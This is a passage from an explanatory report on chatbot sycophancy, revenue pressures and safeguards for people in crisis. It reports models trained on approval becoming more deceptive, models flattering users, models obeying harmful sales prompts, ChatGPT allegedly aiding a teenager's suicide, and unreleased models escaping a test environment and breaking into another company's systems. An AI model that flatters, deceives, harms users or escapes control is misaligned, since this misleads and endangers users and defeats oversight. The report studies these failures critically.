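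The researchers tested small models in situations they chose because they expected trouble. They used no real users, partly for ethical reasons, and the experiment does not measure how often a commercial chatbot behaves like this. It shows that the behaviour can arise from ratings alone, without anybody intending it. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

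El and Zou (2025) added competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They instructed models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. Twenty simulated people read two competing texts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts, and in one variant also trained them to predict the readers' comments.

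The trained models usually won more often than their original versions. They also produced more harmful content in 18 of 20 comparisons. The table gives the share of texts with each problem before and after training with readers' comments.

| Task | Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
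| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

This study's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is correct but was an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. Disinformation in the other model's posts fell by more than a quarter, even though the posts became more popular.

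El and Zou's headline comparison sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but their detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In another case, Qwen's sales pitches won hardly any more often after training, while misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, so we shouldn't assume that every rise in harm comes with a substantial gain in performance.

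The simulated buyers resembled real ones in one test. People shown pairs of pitches preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The overall result supports the fairly modest claim that training a model to win over an audience often makes it somewhat less honest, even when it is instructed to tell the truth.

### What real users approve of

All this matters for chatbots only if real people reward flattery. The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong,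 but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

In the most realistic of three further experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them a version that took their side or one that did not. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

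These last two results are close to what a company measures in an A/B test. The flattering version would have won on preference, and probably on return visits, though the researchers measured only what people said they would do. In another of the experiments, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A good adviser would seldom do either, and some people may have preferred the flattering chatbot simply because the other condemned them. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison lacked a neutral chatbot, and say that when they tried one,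 people often read its replies as agreement. Another limitation is that all the participants were in the United States.

In Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. A language model rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations. It most commonly arose when Claude validated what the user already thought.

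The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, values or actions.

The ratings were lower in some conversations with signs that harm had followed, but not in all of them. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, and approval of these conversations was well below average. Users who had come to believe something false, and in some cases acted on it, still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they did not know that anything had gone wrong.

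These ratings come from the minority of users who press the feedback buttons, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic stresses that users often ask for this kind of help and accept it without argument, so making Claude less flattering would solve only part of the problem.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model picked. Its choices barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The broader reward signal therefore seems to have removed most of the incentive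 for such answers that raw thumbs-up ratings would have created, but it did not discourage them.

### Whether newer models flatter less

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and others behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave users more points in favour of their view than against it, and each, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming in that time, so greater ability does not seem to reduce sycophancy by itself.

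The evidence on whether sycophancy is declining is mixed. Anthropic reports that it has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of them had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger.

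Much of the disagreement probably arises because researchers count different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses several tests that measure quite different behaviours. SycEval counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. ELEPHANT includes a test that presents the same quarrel from each side and counts how often the model tells both people they are right. A model could easily keep to its correct answers and still side with both people in a quarrel. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that SycEval and ELEPHANT have ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

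Rankings of companies therefore need some caution. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared how ten models respond to personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, GPT-5.4 scored relatively low or in the middle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, were among the highest. These scores are useful evidence about how the models handle such conflicts, but they are not a general ranking. Another reason for caution is that language models did the scoring.

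Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem comes from people's preferences. As its title suggests, *Don't Blame The Preferences* challenges the usual explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early finding that larger models more often repeat the answer a user favours, and considers several possible causes, including the preference data, the automated judges used in training, and what a chatbot remembers about its user. Some of the tendency may come from pre-training, since people often agree with one another in the text that models learn from. The case of HH is clearer, because OpenAI added a user feedback signal and got a noticeably more flattering model, but this doesn't show that user feedback explains all the flattery in all 102 models.

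### Whether companies should still use approval

User ratings also do a lot of good. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings cost the company nothing, come from people with real problems, and cover far more situations than any team of testers could invent. Users also exposed HH within a weekend, after OpenAI's pre-launch tests had failed to do so.

Paid raters wouldn't remove the problem, because they can be fooled or flattered too. But Williams and colleagues point out that the model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person.

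Approval is most reliable when users can check the answer themselves. A programmer soon finds out whether the code runs. A traveller whose chatbot falsely reports a booking won't find out until later, and may give a thumbs-up in the meantime. Someone who asks whether they were right in a quarrel may never find out. A company could reasonably give ratings a lot of weight for code and little or none for advice about quarrels.

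OpenAI's promise to emphasise long-term satisfaction is meant to deal with the delay. The business plan example, with approval given a weight of 0.5, shows how far that helps if the company asks users for their rating a month later. Users who have discovered that the flattering answer misled them lower their rating from 0.9 to 0.1, and everyone else leaves it at 0.9. If the rating of the candid answer stays at 0.5, the candid answer wins only when more than a quarter of the flattered users have found out.

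Many users would find out if a business failed, and Anthropic's data suggest that people notice when they have sent a message they regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs continued to approve of the conversations that encouraged them. Waiting longer to ask for their ratings helps only if something changes their minds in the meantime.

Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is a worse substitute. HH did well on daily return visits, and people who have become attached to a chatbot will come back to it for months. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend. By most measures of long-term satisfaction, these users had been very satisfied. OpenAI, which set a new growth target that autumn, later let users choose a friendlier personality.

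Training directly on long-term approval could make matters worse, because a model rewarded over many conversations has more opportunity to change what the user believes. Williams and colleagues tried training over exchanges of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the model much more harmful. They expect manipulation to become more effective as these training methods improve.

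A better safeguard is a measure that doesn't depend on user approval. Testers can present the model with both sides of the same quarrel, or check whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure, and the company can refuse to release a model that fails. The 2% result shows the limit of this approach, since a fixed set of test questions may never cover the kinds of users a model has learned to treat differently. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend also inspecting conversations from training, which only the developer can do.

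## How revenue and user growth influence product decisions

A company can detect that a new version of its chatbot flatters people and still want to release it because more users come back. The temptation depends partly on who pays for the product. A returning user is worth a lot to a company that sells subscriptions to the public, and much less to one that sells coding tools to banks.

### What each kind of income rewards

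Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so the company earns more by keeping them longer. If a fixed share of them cancels every month, the average subscription length in months is one divided by that share. At $20 a month, a 10% cancellation rate means the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. At 8%, the average subscriber stays for twelve and a half months and pays $250. The company earns the same extra revenue whether it keeps subscribers by making the chatbot more useful or by making it harder to give up. It has little reason to want endless chatting, though, because each message uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue.

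Advertising revenue depends on how many people see the ads and how they respond. According to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026), ads in ChatGPT usually follow the answer, and most advertisers pay per click or by results. OpenAI therefore earns almost nothing from a lonely person who talks all night without clicking an ad, while it may earn something from a one-minute conversation about running shoes. This is a better incentive than being paid for attention alone. But it still rewards OpenAI for making ChatGPT a habit, because people who use it for everything will also ask it about shopping. It could also reward answers that leave readers wanting to click.

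Developers and many businesses pay for each token the model reads and writes. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains that as AI agents take more steps per task, they use more tokens, and Anthropic earns more. A seller paid this way could profit from a wasteful model, but its customers would see the higher charges. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic seems to have taken this risk seriously. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5.

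Business contracts reward developers for providing what the buyer wants, which usually includes reliability and security. Unlike most private users, a large company can run its own trials before it signs. However, the buyer may not be the person who talks to the chatbot, as when a shop installs one to sell things to its customers.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI began 2026 with about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to ifeng's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). Business revenue overtook consumer revenue in July (eWeek, *OpenAI’s Reset*, 2026). In the third quarter, businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

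Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts ad revenue at an annualized rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). An annualized rate projects revenue from a recent period over twelve months, so a shopping peak inflates it. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so ads made up roughly 4% to 6% of it.

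Most of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing. At the lower advertising rate, a free user brings in less than $2 a year on average. A subscriber on the $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year, more than a hundred times as much.

Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), though far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. Morningstar attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue to businesses. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and that more than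 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months.

Anthropic therefore has less to gain from keeping lonely people talking, but it has a different reason to release new models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of the company's current revenue. Anthropic would lose sales quickly if it stopped releasing models.

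### Growth targets at OpenAI

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tracking was controversial at the time because colleagues, who were used to judging demonstrations by how impressive they were, asked why usage mattered. Daily return visits were later among the results that favoured the sycophantic update of April 2025.

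In October 2025, two months after the less validating GPT-5 became the default, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

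Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that usage had been flat since the summer. Google's Gemini had meanwhile grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. In early December Altman declared a "code red", telling staff to concentrate on the core chatbot and delay advertising, shopping agents and a daily news digest called Pulse.

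These messages are good evidence that commercial pressure reached the people who decide how ChatGPT behaves, since the head of the product told the whole company that a safer model was a problem for growth. The messages don't show that anyone removed a safeguard to gain the 5%, and a company can also attract users with a faster or more accurate model. That October, OpenAI released an update that it said was better at recognising distress, and it later reported better answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5.2, which it released during the code red. Altman was also willing to delay advertising revenue to improve the product.

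Platformer concludes that people arguing for growth and engagement were increasingly winning debates inside OpenAI. Its columnist, who discloses having a partner who works at Anthropic, cites Sora, OpenAI's app for scrolling through AI-made videos. One executive said that Sora had launched with weaker copyright protections than rights holders expected to make it more competitive.

OpenAI has since changed its main target. *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff on 3 December 2026 that the number of users was no longer the main measure. The new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which gives money more weight the sooner it arrives. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for instance, $100 expected in two years counts as about $69. Revenue was nearly 20% below the company's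 internal target, and OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027.

The change gives managers less reason to pursue daily visits from people who will never pay, which is probably good for some of those people. It also makes a subscriber who can't bear to cancel more valuable. Revenue, discounted or not, leaves out the cost of lawsuits and lost trust, so managers have to weigh those separately.

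### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and its cheapest paid plan. The test began in February. OpenAI said beforehand that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that ads would be labelled. It also said it would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics, and that it did not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it.

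Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in The New York Times. Hitzig did not object to all advertising and expected the first ads to follow the company's rules, but worried about later versions. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their marriages and their beliefs about God, and Hitzig argued that a company that depends on advertising will have strong reasons to loosen its rules about using what they said. Facebook, Hitzig argued, had also made promises about privacy and then eroded them under pressure from its advertising business.

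OpenAI answers such criticism by pointing to the limits and to access. Altman argued that month that billions of people cannot pay for a subscription, and that advertising lets them use a good chatbot anyway. This is a serious argument, since many of them would otherwise have a weaker model or none.

Ten months of advertising can't settle a disagreement about what OpenAI will do when much more of its income depends on ads. Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise by putting the same questions to accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers, but they can't see what OpenAI rewards in training or in its A/B tests. Those are the places where an advertising business would be most likely to change the chatbot without visibly breaking the rules.

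Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising, and it mocked chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. It reasoned that people tell Claude private things and that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to steer those conversations towards a sale. Refusing ads removes that incentive, but it costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because few members of the public use Claude and most of its revenue already comes from businesses. The refusal also doesn't settle how Anthropic handles other commercial pressures. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that in the prospectus Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

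Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that the company was training chatbots to bring people back by sending unprompted follow-ups to earlier conversations. Meta restricted these messages to people who had recently written to the bot several times. In December 2025, it also began using what people tell its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. A conversation about hiking can therefore earn Meta money through ads on Instagram, even if no ads appear in the chat.

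### Erotic content and the end of GPT-4o

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI had to decide how to treat emotionally attached users. In 2020 its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many people fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought that supplying Replika was too risky, while others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

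In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman announced that OpenAI would lift its erotica ban for adults because, he said, it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. In December, Simo told reporters that the "adult mode" would arrive in the first quarter of 2026.

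The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic chatbot. This doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the plan for safety reasons, because the company was also winding down Sora and other side products that year to concentrate on coding and business customers. An erotic chatbot would have fit that strategy poorly even if it had been harmless.

OpenAI took longer to retire GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite further protests from attached users, some of whom described the loss as a bereavement. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

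The August decision is more revealing than the February one because OpenAI already knew that GPT-4o was too flattering, yet gave it back to the customers most attached to it. There is a humane case for doing so, since losing a companion overnight can also hurt people. By February, keeping the model had become a commercial risk because families were suing over conversations with it, while retiring it would cost very little revenue and newer models had friendlier settings.

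### What models do when told to maximise sales

A company that builds a chatbot on a frontier model writes the system prompt, and can tell the model to put sales first. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how far eight models would follow such instructions when the customer's safety was at risk. They wrote 32 situations in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. Each gave the model a list of products, and those with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer. In one, a diabetic asked about a sugary supplement.

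The researchers ran every situation with five system prompts, the mildest of which described a neutral assistant. In the harshest, they told the model that only revenue mattered and that it should leave out warnings that might make a customer hesitate. One language model played the customer, and another scored the conversation from 1, for protecting the customer, to 10, for complete obedience to the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. The table gives the rates they report for the harshest prompt.

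| Model | All situations | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Grok told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from calling the doctor. Gemini recommended a cleaning product after writing in its reasoning that the product would give off toxic gas. As the possible harm grew from minor to critical, five of the eight models did somewhat worse, and the other three showed no clear trend.

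Claude models played the customer and scored the conversations, which could have favoured Claude Opus 4.5. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as judges, they gave Claude models a similar advantage, and human scores for 100 conversations agreed closely with Claude's.

The exact rates are less reliable than the ranking. Petrova and Burden report that the harshest prompt raised the average score by 504% from a baseline of 1.08, which would bring it to about 6.5. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which fewer than a quarter of conversations reach 7 and two models almost never do. Sales instructions also don't explain every failure. In one of the worst conversations, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old hide a trip to Syria from their parents, although its neutral prompt told it to put safety first.

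The experiment measures how models respond to ruthless instructions, not how OpenAI, Google or any other developer makes decisions. Few real shops would write a prompt as crude as the harshest one tested. The main lesson for developers is that they can train a model to refuse such orders, as the results for Claude and GPT-5.2 show. Since both models are from late 2025 and all the situations were simulated and in English, the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots on sale a year later.

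### Which failures cost a company money

There is a good case that profit and safety often favor the same decisions. Users' complaints forced OpenAI to withdraw the April 2025 update that made its chatbot flatter them, and by November the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In 2026, after unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that kind. eWeek points out that slowing down could hurt OpenAI commercially, but that going ahead without better controls could lose it the trust of business buyers, who plan to rely on a supplier for years.

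The experiment with sales prompts weakly supports the idea that business buyers pay for reliability. The two models that failed least often came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both earn most of their revenue from businesses. However, Google also sells its models to businesses, and Gemini 3 Pro failed about a third of the time.

Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is surely why most people return. OpenAI could distinguish useful visits from dependence by breaking down return visits by subject and length of conversation. Growth in spreadsheet questions would be reassuring, but four-hour personal conversations at night would need investigating if they became more common.

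A company loses customers over a failure when they notice it, blame the product and can go elsewhere. Code that doesn't run meets all three conditions, as does a leak of a client's files. Business buyers are good at spotting such faults, but they also object to high prices, and a safeguard that makes each answer slower or more expensive may lose the company a sale.

People whom the chatbot has misled, or who have stopped seeing friends to talk to it every evening, may keep using it. Even when they do leave, they are too few to have much effect on user growth. If everyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania gave up ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose 0.07% of its weekly users, a small loss compared with a growth target of 5%.

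Other victims were never customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. In December 2025 the estate of a woman killed by her son sued OpenAI, alleging that he had a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT before the killing. A lawsuit can make a company pay for such a harm, but it is slow and depends on someone finding the conversations.

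## Safeguards for people in crisis and for minors

Safety tests for malicious use are fairly simple. Testers ask the model for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, and the model passes if it refuses. Most of the tests GPT-4o had to pass in spring 2025 were of this kind.

These tests reveal little about how a model will treat customers in crisis, because they often ask for nothing forbidden. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and excitedly tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A friendly, curious reply would break no rule about dangerous information, but it could encourage a manic person to drive.

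Refusing also achieves less here. It denies a would-be weapon maker help, but a suicidal person who is refused is still suicidal. Testers therefore have to judge whether an answer helps, and because people return to the same subject for weeks, they have to judge both the first answer and the three-hundredth.

In August 2025 the journal Psychiatric Services published a RAND Corporation study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbots were generally careful with requests for specific instructions but inconsistent with less extreme questions that could still lead to harm.

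### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high-school student in Orange County, California, who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman. In 2024 a mother had already sued another chatbot company, Character Technologies, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The company denied her allegations.

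The Raines allege that ChatGPT won their son Adam's confidence over several months, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025). Their complaint relies heavily on counts from the chats to argue that OpenAI was able to detect the crisis and step in, but did not. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the complaint's claims that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The complaint also says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

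Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested that Adam call a crisis line, but that it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended and included practical instructions in its last messages to him. They date his first conversations about suicide to March 2025, but according to the complaint, ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. PolitiFact adds that OpenAI accused him of breaking its terms of use, which prohibit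 using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The Decoder reports that the lawyers also argued he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

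The two sides' numbers could all be correct. A message that gives a suicide hotline's number also mentions suicide, so 1,275 is not a count of harmful replies. The replies between the 100 referrals may still have been unsafe. If OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals and the count of 377 flagged messages are both right, ChatGPT directed Adam to help about once for every four messages that OpenAI's own system flagged.

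Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they are a poor defence of the safeguards. The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 lawsuits when the proceeding began, and lawyers were still filing new ones in October 2026.

### How safeguards weaken in long conversations

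On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The company said ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain the cause. One likely factor is that a model bases each word on the whole conversation so far, so a long run of intimate, agreeable messages can outweigh what it learned in safety training.

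Long conversations would be riskier than short ones even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 2% over 20 replies and 26% over 300. If the safeguards also weaken as the conversation goes on, the risk grows faster.

Warning signs can also be spread across separate chats. On Monday someone may write about wanting to die, and on Thursday they may ask a question that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy the company introduced in May 2026. When a conversation raises a serious concern, a model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT can take it into account in later chats.

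OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests that ran across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The company does not give the starting rates, but if the 50% figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before, and the earlier system failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but it is still high for a weakness the company had acknowledged more than eight months earlier.

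The summaries can also contain mistakes. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An incorrect summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a healthy person as suicidal for some time, and that person might never learn why.

### Whether heavy use makes people lonelier

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024, when it began working with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the resulting trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person a daily personal topic, a daily practical topic or no topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

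Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it. None of the assigned versions made a significant difference to these outcomes. With about 327 people using each type of interface, a trial like this can usually detect differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect by convention. A large average effect of voice is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a serious effect on a few people.

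An earlier analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favorable to voice. It reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for how long each person used it. That adjustment can mislead, because whether people are given voice or text may affect how long they use the chatbot.

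The clearest pattern in the trial was that the participants who used ChatGPT most ended up socialising less and depending on it more. As a group, the 981 people who finished were less lonely at the end of the month than at the start, but they spent less time with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Of the 2,539 people recruited, three in five did not finish, and they may have differed from those who did.

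Phang and colleagues' companion study surveyed ordinary customers, comparing 1,743 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with 2,333 randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not. The answers may not be typical, because they came from people who chose to respond to a pop-up on the website when voice mode had only recently spread beyond phones.

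The researchers also used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed almost none. In the top tenth it appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these differences.

None of this establishes that heavy use makes people worse off, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either change causing the other. Hedrih (2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries that found signs of influence in both directions: loneliness led people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company was followed by more loneliness. Knowing which came first helps, but a third factor could still explain both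 the loneliness and the chatbot use.

To test whether chatbot use causes harm, researchers have to assign people to use chatbots. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants. Those who talked to the chatbots enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the control group. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with family and friends.

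This is much stronger evidence of causation than the MIT trial provides. However, researchers told the chatbot users to talk about personal matters, and people who choose to do so may react differently. The control group had no equivalent task, so some of the harm may have come from thinking about one's problems every day rather than from the chatbot.

Smaller trials that compared chatbot use with other activities found no harm and little benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games and found no significant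 difference in loneliness or social health, though the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), whose experiments found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. In the week-long experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. This could have made the chatbot look more effective than it was, although the researchers tried to correct for it. As Stanford Social Innovation Review notes, they limit their claim to momentary loneliness over a day or a week. Chatting every evening could well relieve a person's loneliness each time and still leave them with fewer friends after a month.

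### Crisis responses and routing to other models

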